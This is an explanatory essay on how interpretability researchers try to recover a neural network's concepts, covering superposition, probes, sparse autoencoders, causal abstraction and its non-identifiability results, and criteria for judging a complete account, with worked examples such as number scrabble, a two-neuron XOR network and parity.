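# Recovering and Checking a Neural Network's Ontology

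## What a model's ontology is and how researchers look for it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, not from rules written by a programmer. An automatic training procedure sets these numbers by trial and correction. During training, the network learns to represent its inputs with categories and quantities that help with its task, which may not match the ones a person would use. A model's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to represent its inputs and the world, together with the relations among those concepts. Nobody writes the ontology down, so interpretability researchers try to recover it from the numbers.

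A children's game shows why watching a model's behaviour may not be enough. One player plays ordinary tic-tac-toe: mark an empty cell on a three-by-three grid each turn, and win with three marks in a line. Another player has never seen a grid. This player picks a whole number from 1 to 9 that nobody has taken yet, and wins by holding three numbers that add up to 15. The two are playing the same game. Write the numbers into the grid like this:

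```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three cells does. If a referee translated "top left" into "2" and back, the two players could play each other without noticing anything odd. An observer who saw only a coded list of moves could not tell which player was adding numbers.

The difference shows when the question changes. If the target rises from 15 to 16, the adder just uses the new total, but the grid player faces eight winning triples, such as 1, 6 and 9, none of which forms a line. If diagonals no longer count, the grid player barely has to adjust, but the adder must memorise that 2, 5, 8 and 4, 5, 6 no longer win, an exception that arithmetic doesn't explain. Asking whether two moves are next to each other is trivial for the grid player and baffling for the adder. Herbert Simon, who called the adding version number scrabble, used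 it to illustrate how much of problem solving depends on the choice of representation. *Transparent representation*, a page of notes on design, quotes the extreme form of his view: "Solving a problem simply means representing it so as to make the solution transparent."

A network that learned this game from coded records could play by adding numbers, by using a grid, or in some other way. Researchers could not tell which from its score. They might be able to tell from how it behaves under a new rule, but by then it may be too late for the answer to be useful.

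### What the word covers

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model's ontology as how it "carves up and represents the world conceptually". Two older uses of the word can be confused with this one. In computer science, an ontology is a document that lists classes and the relations allowed between them. An engineer building a medical database might list drug, disease and patient as classes, and specify that a drug can treat a disease. Anyone can read that document, but a model has no such file. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. A model's ontology doesn't show what exists, since a language model can have a concept of a unicorn.

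People who work on AI disagree about how to define ontology precisely. One commenter in the online discussion *Deconfusing Ontology in AI Alignment* offers two simplified pictures. If a hypothesis about the world is a program, its ontology is the set of variables and functions the program defines. If a learner builds a probabilistic model, its ontology is the set of latent variables in the statistical sense (quantities the learner never observes and has to infer) and their relations to the data and to each other. Another reply uses a much broader definition, under which even a light sensor that switches a wire between high and low voltage has an ontology with two categories.

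Real networks process an input in many steps, each re-describing the result of the previous one, so a model's concepts may sit at several depths at once. The same discussion describes a simpler picture of the mind, in which one stage translates the input into concepts and a later stage reasons with them, but real networks have no marked boundary between these stages.

Papers differ on what counts as a concept. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of one extraction method, defines concepts through descriptions in ordinary language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept more broadly as a coherent, reusable unit of information in the network, and holds that only some concepts are intelligible to people. The broader definition is safer for this subject because a definition that admits only what people can already describe would make every recovered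 ontology look human by construction.

### Weights, activations and features

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called *weights*, and adds up the results. In a common design, it then replaces every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The resulting list is the layer's *activation*, which becomes the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the network's input.

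According to *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders*, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and passes a list of 12,288 numbers from layer to layer for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). Two numbers define a point on a sheet of paper, or equally the arrow from the origin to that point. In the same way, a list of 12,288 numbers defines an arrow in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same algebra applies.

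The obvious place to look for concepts is in the individual positions of the list, called *neurons*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a neuron stands for "blue" if its value is large whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise, and if changing the value by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Some neurons behave roughly like this, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

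Researchers therefore often look for concepts in directions that cut across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and the activation is a weighted sum of those directions:

$$a = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

Here $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition* gives a made-up example in which a model produces the word "prince" because its activation was 2 times a "royal" direction plus 0.5 times a "male" direction plus 3 times a "young" direction. In the best-known illustration, which uses vectors that represent words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

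The term "feature" has no settled meaning. As *What the Hell Is a Representation, Anyway?* points out, researchers sometimes mean something inside the network and sometimes a property of the world that the network responds to, such as a cat's whiskers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the internal objects called features. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions are elusive. Here, a feature is a candidate unit of representation inside a network, often a direction. It is only a candidate because a direction that someone has found may not be a concept the model uses.

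Some concepts may lie along a curve or surface in activation space, called a *concept manifold*, rather than along a single direction. For example, the months of the year form a cycle in which January follows December, but a straight line never returns to its start.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with 12,288 dimensions can have at most 12,288 directions at right angles to one another, but a model of the world's text might need many more concepts than that. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

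The smallest case fits on a sheet of paper. Suppose a layer has two numbers and has to store three features, "dogs", "tax law" and "chess". Place the three directions at equal angles, 120 degrees apart:

- dogs: (1, 0)
- tax law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. A text about dogs, at strength 2, gives the activation (2, 0). The readings are 2 for dogs, −1 for tax law and −1 for chess. The two false readings are called *interference* and occur because the directions overlap. Both are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and leaves only the reading for dogs.

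If a text is about both dogs and tax law, each at strength 2, the activation is roughly (1, 1.73), and the readings are 1, 1 and −2. The right features are detected, but at half strength. The scheme works well only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and two seldom occur together, as with dogs and tax law.

Elhage and colleagues built small artificial networks to study this trade-off. One had to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, networks of this type stored more of them, with some interference between them. If large models do the same, researchers who examine neurons one at a time will mostly find mixtures of features.

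### Probes and interventions

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability methods by where they start. A researcher can start with a concept and search for the part of the network that represents it, or split the network into parts and then work out what each part does.

The standard tool for the search is the *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from activations. To look for "past tense", say, a researcher collects sentences, labels each one as past or not, runs them through the network and records the activation $a$ at some layer. The probe then learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

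$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

is close to 1 for past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the rest, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on sentences it has not seen, the activations contain information about tense, and $w$ is a candidate direction for it.

Probes have two well-known limits. They can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of and can label. And, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, they detect correlation, so the activations may contain information that the network does not use.

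In the tic-tac-toe example, suppose a network has learned to play by adding, and a researcher who thinks in grids trains a probe for "this move is a corner". The even numbers occupy exactly the four corners of the square above, so the probe could score perfectly by detecting evenness. More data would not expose the error, because the two labels agree on all nine moves. To tell "corner" from "even", the researcher has to look at how the concept connects to others, by checking whether the network goes on to compare neighbouring cells or to add. This is one reason to count relations as part of an ontology.

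In an *intervention*, researchers directly test what a network uses by changing an activation and seeing how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of France is" but replaces some of its activations with those it computed for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, those activations carried the difference between the two countries. They may also have carried what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city, but this swap cannot show that. Other interventions set part of an activation to zero or add a chosen direction to it (called steering).

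### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the search for unfamiliar concepts has relied on *sparse autoencoders* because, unlike probes, they don't need a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction, called a *latent* (the term is unrelated to unobserved variables in statistics).

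The work has two steps, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes as follows, with ReLU as one choice for the function $\sigma$ in the first line:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$
$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $f(x)$, a list that gives the strength of each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds everything up, which yields a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both steps to make a loss as small as possible. In its common form the loss is

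$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each entry. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set how heavily the penalty is weighted.

Take the two-number layer from before and a dictionary with three entries: dogs, tax law and chess, in the directions given above. The activation is (2, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Here is what four possible codes would cost:

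| Code (dogs, tax law, chess) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1.95, 0, 0) | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The second and third codes both rebuild the activation perfectly, so only the penalty favors "dogs" over "a lot of dogs, plus some tax law and some chess". The code in the last row has the lowest total of error and penalty, but it slightly understates the dogs, because reducing their strength a little lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. With $\lambda$ at 4 or more, the code with the lowest total for this activation would be all zeros, and the dogs would drop out of the description. *Position* describes an alternative that removes the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest entries of each code, and sets the others to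 zero.

A real autoencoder has to learn its directions from activations collected while the model processes a broad range of text, usually at one location in the network at a time. For GPT-3, a dictionary four times as wide as the layer would have 49,152 entries, and researchers typically aim for fewer than 100 of them to be active at once.

The dictionary's entries are unlabeled. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes labeling an entry by collecting the texts on which it is active and asking a language model what they have in common. Researchers can also use the dictionary to change what the network computes. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives the general form of such an intervention as $f_z = h^{-1} \circ f_c \circ h$, where the extractor $h$ translates the activation into concepts, $f_c$ changes them,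 and $h^{-1}$ translates the result back. In the small example, the encoder serves as $h$ and the decoder stands in for its inverse. We can change the code from (1.95, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1.95), decode it to about (−0.98, −1.69), and put that back into the network. If the dictionary is right, the network should now continue a text about dogs as if it were about chess.

A sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't measure meaning or what the original network does with its activations. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* notes that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own entry, reconstructing each one perfectly with a single active entry, and be "totally uninteresting". A low loss is some evidence that the dictionary fits the activations, but it is a further claim that the dictionary's entries are the model's concepts.

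### Three open questions

Goodfire argues that researchers must know a network's concepts before they can understand its algorithms, since an algorithm consists of operations on representations. But the operations may be the best guide to the concepts, in which case researchers would have to study both together. Which view is right affects what researchers should work on first.

A complete account of a model's ontology would be *holistic*, meaning that it would cover the whole set of concepts and the relations between them. A labelled dictionary of concepts, however long, would leave out those relations. For example, a list of the numbers 1 to 9 would not tell anyone that the adder adds. Researchers would also need to know the account's *coverage*, the share of the concepts a model uses that the recovered ontology includes, which is hard to measure when nobody knows the total.

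Researchers can ask a human player how they chose a move, but for a large language model they have no known correct set of concepts to check an account against, and several different sets may fit the same activations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* explains that this would matter in practice because the same change to a concept would change the network differently under two rival extractions. Concepts are *identifiable* if the available evidence determines them up to differences that do not matter, such as relabelling. If they are not identifiable, a dictionary of concepts could pass every test so far and still describe concepts the network does not use.

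## The argument that concepts must be understood before algorithms

The argument for studying concepts first starts from a comparison with ordinary software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compared studying a trained network to reverse engineering a program without its source code. In his comparison, the network's weights correspond to the program's instructions, its activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable, a place in memory that holds one meaningful value.

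The line `y = x + 5` may add a delivery charge to the price of a book or a bonus to a player's score. Nobody can tell what it is for without knowing what x and y are. Reverse engineers don't have the names of the variables, and they may not even know where one variable stops and the next begins. Olah argues that researchers face nearly the same problem with neural networks. Each weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so researchers can understand the weight only if they understand both activations.

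He also explains why the activations have to be split up. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand the network by going through its inputs. Computer programs have the same problem, but programmers can manage it because code is a finite description of what a program does, and because they can reason about its variables separately. Olah concludes that splitting activations into separately understandable parts is arguably the central task of the field. He puts it ahead of modularity, the division of a network into self-contained sections, which many people would consider central. His reason is that a program written as one giant function is hard to understand, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying".

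### Wentworth's objection to choosing the units

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that researchers are not free to choose where to split the activations. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology".

Wentworth illustrates the point with a badly divided project. A manager sets up one team to build a pile of rocks and another to test widgets, and tells them to consult each other only about office space. A widget tester then proposes to pay someone to take all the rocks away, and to install a resonator that will shake the whole building. Neither idea affects the allocation of office space, so the manager sees no need to check with the rock team. But both would interfere with building the pile, so the two teams' work is not independent. Wentworth thinks that the problem determines which divisions work, and that people have to study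 the problem to find them.

Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers repeat the manager's mistake when they declare that neurons, directions or simple components of the weight matrices are the natural units. These are all easy to measure. When such a unit turns out to be polysemantic, he takes this as a sign that somebody picked the unit instead of discovering it. Similarly, if a researcher needs an absurdly large decision tree to describe a network, Wentworth would blame the choice of a tree rather than conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated.

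This argument holds only if there are concepts to discover. Wentworth's main example is a gas in a closed box. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their positions and speeds soon makes a detailed forecast useless. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction. This is true for any observer who isn't omniscient, so he expects very different minds, including artificial ones, to settle on the same few quantities.

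### The combined argument

Neither author sets out the following argument in full, but their claims fit together like this:

1. A weight links activations, so nobody can understand what it does without knowing what those activations represent.
2. A layer's activation has too many dimensions to understand as a whole, so researchers must divide it into parts that they can understand separately.
3. Some divisions match the way the network represents things and others do not, and researchers have to discover the ones that match.
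4. Researchers picked neurons, directions and simple weight components for convenience, and the mixed responses of these units show that they do not match.
5. Therefore, researchers must find a network's concepts before they can understand its algorithms.

Premise 1 is hard to fault, but it doesn't show that concepts must be understood before algorithms. In the same passage, Olah adds that x and y ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them. A programmer who sees the program later print y next to a currency sign learns from that operation that x is probably a price. Olah's account of why features often line up with neurons also starts from operations. Functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons convenient places to keep information, much as programmers tend to store data in bytes when the processor works on bytes.

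Olah points out an exception to premise 2. In attention-only transformers, which are language models without the usual layers of neurons, researchers can use the linearity of the operations to describe them in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, without variables in between. Most networks don't allow this. Another possible way around the premise is to study only the inputs that occur in practice, an approach Olah once favoured. He now doubts that this helps enough, because even a realistic photograph can change in a huge number of ways. For instance, any object could enter from any side of the frame.

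Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because superposition can make even a correct unit seem slightly polysemantic, as when the text about dogs gave false readings for tax law and chess. Wentworth accepts units that have a single meaning only approximately, as long as the approximation doesn't break down under new conditions. But then a mixed response is not enough to reject a unit, and researchers also have to test the unit under new conditions.

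That leaves premise 3, which assumes that a network's workings favour some divisions over others, and that researchers could find out which.

### One network with two algorithms

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Each input $x_1$, $x_2$ is either 0 or 1, and the network computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

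The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or".

If we read the neurons one at a time, the network counts the ones in its input. The value of $h_1$ is the number of ones, and $h_2$ is 1 only if there are two of them. The output is the count minus a correction that reduces a count of two to zero.

Now define $a = h_1 - h_2$ and $b = h_2$. Since $h_1 = a + b$, the output becomes $(a + b) - 2b = a - b$.

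| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The column for $a$ is the logical function OR (at least one input is 1) and the column for $b$ is AND (both inputs are 1). On this reading, the network computes OR and AND and subtracts one from the other, without counting anything. The activations and weights are the same as before, but the algorithm is different. The weight of −2, which the counting algorithm needs for its correction, doesn't appear in the logical one.

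We cannot tell which algorithm the network uses by replacing a variable and checking the algorithm's prediction against the network's output. Both algorithms pass every test of this kind, because each is an exact rewriting of the same arithmetic. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 1, 1 and then replace $h_2$ with 0, its value for the inputs 0, 1. The counting algorithm predicts 2 − 0 = 2, and the network outputs 2. Suppose instead that we replace AND with 0 and leave OR at 1, which requires setting $h_1$ to 1 and $h_2$ to 0. The logical algorithm predicts 1 − 0 = 1, and the network outputs 1.

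The difference between the two readings still matters to anyone who wants to change the network. Both contain a variable that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Switching it off gives an output of 2 if we hold the count fixed, and 1 if we hold OR fixed. So we can't say what this variable does until we have chosen the other one.

Unfamiliar inputs help a little. If we feed in 2 and 0, $h_2$ is 1 although only one input is on, so "AND" was the wrong name for it and "the amount by which the total exceeds one" is better. But we could keep the variables $a$ and $b$ and rename them, with $a$ as the total capped at one, so the new input doesn't determine which pair of variables to use.

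### When any algorithm fits any network

The swaps in this example are a small case of *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and choose an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activation as a new list of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to each variable, as we did with $a$ and $b$. Then they run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's numbers from one run into the other, and let that run finish. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually train the alignment map to make this score as high as possible.

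Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table, identifying each input from its activations and supplying whatever activation leads to the algorithm's answer.

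The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. One used a small network that receives two pairs of items and returns true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With maps that could only rotate or reflect the activation, this algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third, which might suggest that it runs early in the network. With flexible maps it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggested where the algorithm runs. The most flexible map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

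The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with flexible alignment maps, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly before any training. Those untrained models could not carry out the algorithm, so the match must have come from the alignment map.

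This result has limits. One algorithm for the matching task, which copied the first item into a variable, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible maps were not powerful enough for it. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, but a map trained on sentences with some names scored low on sentences with others. Testing on new material therefore catches some of the false matches.

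This is probably the best evidence for putting concepts first. If researchers assume nothing about how a network encodes its concepts, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect match with an algorithm. But the assumption they need is about the form of the encoding, for example that each concept has its own direction, which is much less than a finished list of concepts.

It also may not be enough. A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical English language model that is normal except for one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can pick out an axis halfway between the neuron's axis and that direction. If researchers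 copy the value on this halfway axis from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, the verb becomes plural, as if the model followed a rule that women take plural verbs.

The researchers then found the same false rule in a real model, Pythia-1b. They next tested a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a two-dimensional part of the activation in which swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But erasing those two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently makes little use of them when it adds. A backup elsewhere in the model could also explain the small drop, but the geometry suggests otherwise, because the direction that distinguished the inputs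 was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

Such errors would be harder to make if only rotations were allowed, though *Parasite Features* includes a proof that they can still occur under stricter conditions. This restriction would also rule out the OR-minus-AND reading of the small network, because the axes for $a$ and $b$ are not at right angles. That seems a poor reason to conclude that the network counts. The researchers would have decided the question by choosing which maps to permit, which is what Wentworth warns against.

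### Counting the explanations of a small network

Even with much simpler maps, a network can have a large number of explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their first example network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They restricted the explanations to combinations of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and searched for them in two ways.

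One search began by looking for *circuits*, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections that run on their own after researchers delete the rest. The team found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in a circuit, they then looked for ways to divide its activations into 0s and 1s so that it behaved as a logic gate. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

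The other search began with an algorithm and looked for it inside the network. The team tried just two algorithms for XOR, using swaps like those described above. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree about concepts. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and all 159 matches involve only two algorithms. The whole network also may not rely on a circuit that can compute XOR by itself. Still, two different algorithms passed the swap test perfectly in the same network, and a tighter limit on the permitted maps did not prevent this.

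Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not list the interpretations of a network that size. Nobody has run an exhaustive search of this kind on a large language model.

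However, when the team trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. This may be because a network with more tasks has less room for redundant mechanisms, and because several tasks use the same activations. In our two-neuron example, a second output that computed the number of ones could use $h_1$ directly, which would give some support to the counting interpretation. A second output that computed OR would have to use $h_1 - h_2$, which would favour the other interpretation. Large language models perform an enormous number of tasks, so reuse may narrow the choice of interpretations more than these toy networks suggest, but the experiment didn't test this because it stopped at six gates.

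### Whether concepts come first

In one sense, concepts do determine algorithms. Once we had chosen $a$ and $b$, we could see from the weights that the network subtracts one from the other, with no further choice to make. Likewise, once Méloux and colleagues had decided which activations counted as 0 and 1 for a neuron and its inputs, they could read off the logic gate. But the algorithm does not determine the concepts, since they could fix the algorithm and still find it in several places. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the corresponding theoretical point that a network and an algorithm can agree under all matching interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable.

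But this doesn't tell researchers how to find the right concepts. To choose between two candidate sets, they have to look at how the network uses them. The evidence against the carried 1 in Llama came from removing it and checking whether addition got worse. Whether other tasks reuse a concept is also a fact about the computation.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction but accept this dependence. They argue that whether a system carries out an algorithm is relative to the translations one allows, and that the description of the algorithm helps divide the system into variables. In one example, a component of a circuit solves the whole matching task in one step. A suitable reversible translation turns the circuit into one that checks the two pairs separately and then compares the results. But changing one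 "variable" in the translated circuit can mean replacing the function that another component computes. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether the original circuit carries out the two-step algorithm, and suggest judging such questions by how well the explanation predicts and generalises.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more confident that there is a single right answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares features to subatomic particles, which scientists had to posit before they could detect them. It holds that each network has one ideal explanation and judges other explanations by how closely their intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This standard would rule out an algorithm that reaches the right answers through different intermediate steps. It is less clear that it would distinguish counting from OR minus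 AND, since either pair of variables is enough to recover the exact activations. If the match has to hold neuron by neuron, this standard would favor counting, but it would also favor neurons in general, including polysemantic ones. Their account also doesn't put concepts before algorithms, since it follows the neuroscientist David Marr in treating representation and algorithm as parts of a single level of description.

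The choice also may not always matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict the output of our small network can likewise use whichever reading is easier. But the choice matters if they plan to switch off one of its concepts, because the result depends on the reading.

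These results don't refute Wentworth's claim that there are natural divisions to find, because they concern researchers' tests, not what exists in the network. But he doesn't have a method for finding the divisions yet. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he reports that his theory of natural latents covers what information a system passes around much better than it covers how to represent that information. He calls how networks represent the structure of their environment "wide open". One reader of the update objects that some concepts, such as humour, may depend on the kind of mind that holds them, in which case studying the world would not be enough to find them.

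The argument is a sound warning against picking units because they are easy to measure, and it is right about what a finished explanation has to contain. But it doesn't give researchers a reason to complete a list of concepts before they look at the computation. Some now split up the weights first, hoping that the units of computation will reveal the concepts.

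## What a complete ontology would contain

Whether researchers start from the activations or from the weights, they need some idea of what a finished account would look like. Suppose a language model has concepts for the months of the year. A list of twelve directions with labels from "January" to "December" would be a start, but a complete account would have to specify four things:

- the inventory, or which concepts the model has (the twelve months, and perhaps also "summer" or "end of the tax year")
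- their relations and geometry (April follows March and belongs to spring, and the months may lie on a circle in activation space)
- what each concept refers to (whether "May" stands for the month or only for the word, which is also a verb)
- which computations use it (such as a step that works out which month comes three months after November)

A full description of the relations between concepts can leave open what the concepts refer to. In number scrabble, suppose we know which triples of the adder's nine concepts win, but not which concept is which number. If we replace every number n with 10 − n, 2 becomes 8, but any three numbers that added up to 15 still do, because 30 − 15 = 15. So we can't tell from the winning triples whether a concept is 2 or 8. We would have to look at what activates it, such as the other player calling out "two".

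*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), describes two principles that many theories use to link an internal state to what it represents. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons in the brain represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. According to the use principle, a state represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions about use. Chalmers thinks the information principle works less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle handles these better but often leaves "many indeterminacies", so he favours theories that draw on both.

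### Five criteria for judging an account

A large model comes with no answer key, so researchers have to judge an account of its concepts in other ways. Five criteria cover most of what they want from one:

1. Coverage: what share of the concepts the model uses does the account include?
2. Sufficiency: could someone reproduce the model's behaviour from the account alone, including on new inputs?
3. Economy: does the account manage this without concepts it doesn't need?
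4. Stability: would a different method, or a second run of the same method, find the same concepts?
5. Correct translation: do the descriptions in human language match what the concepts refer to and how the model uses them?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that makes sufficiency and translation more precise. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The proposed world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. For the network to contain it, the following has to hold:

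$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Here $w$ is the state of the living room, $\alpha$ turns it into a camera image, $f_1$ is the first part of the network, and $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's position on the plan. The function $g$ reads a position off the activations, and the equation requires that position to be correct. For the network to use the floor plan, the position must also be enough to determine what the motors do.

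Li and colleagues require $g$ to be simple, for example linear, which guards against the empty matches that flexible alignment maps allow. They also want to exclude cases where an equally simple function could compute the answer directly from the input. Word co-occurrence statistics, for example, already contain a rough linear model of gender and of countries and their capitals. If a network receives these statistics as input, finding the same model inside it is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

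An account can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Such a table would be sufficient but very uneconomical. Describing the adder's even numbers as "corners" gives the right answer on all nine moves, but it is a mistranslation. Two methods may agree only because they share a false assumption, so stability means more if the methods are very different. Coverage depends on how one counts concepts. An account could include 99% of a model's concepts, weighted by how often the model uses them, and still omit one that matters only in an emergency.

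### A case with one right answer

For some simple tasks, we can derive the complete list of concepts mathematically. Suppose a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and has to output at the end whether the number of 1s was even. The only thing it needs to remember along the way is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

Call the part it has already read the history. Two histories count as the same state if no continuation could ever tell them apart. Formally, if $L$ is the set of strings with an even number of ones, then

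$$x \sim y \quad \text{if, for every continuation } z, \quad xz \in L \text{ exactly when } yz \in L$$

This is the *Myhill–Nerode equivalence*. The table shows whether the whole string has an even number of ones for a few histories and continuations:

| History | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 1 | Add 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes | no | yes |
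| 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 10 | no | no | yes | no |

There are only two kinds of row, however many histories we check. The total number of ones is the number in the history plus the number in the continuation, so the history matters only through whether it has an even or odd number of ones. The empty continuation separates even histories from odd ones. The two states are therefore "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 0 keeps the state the same, and reading a 1 switches it.

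John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that this works in general. A machine with finitely many states can recognise a set of strings if and only if the equivalence divides the histories into finitely many groups. The smallest such machine has one state per group, and any two machines of that size that recognise the set are identical except for the names of their states. For the parity task, the two-state account fully meets all five criteria. It misses nothing the task requires, predicts every answer, can't be smaller, is the same for anyone who looks for the smallest machine, and has an obvious translation.

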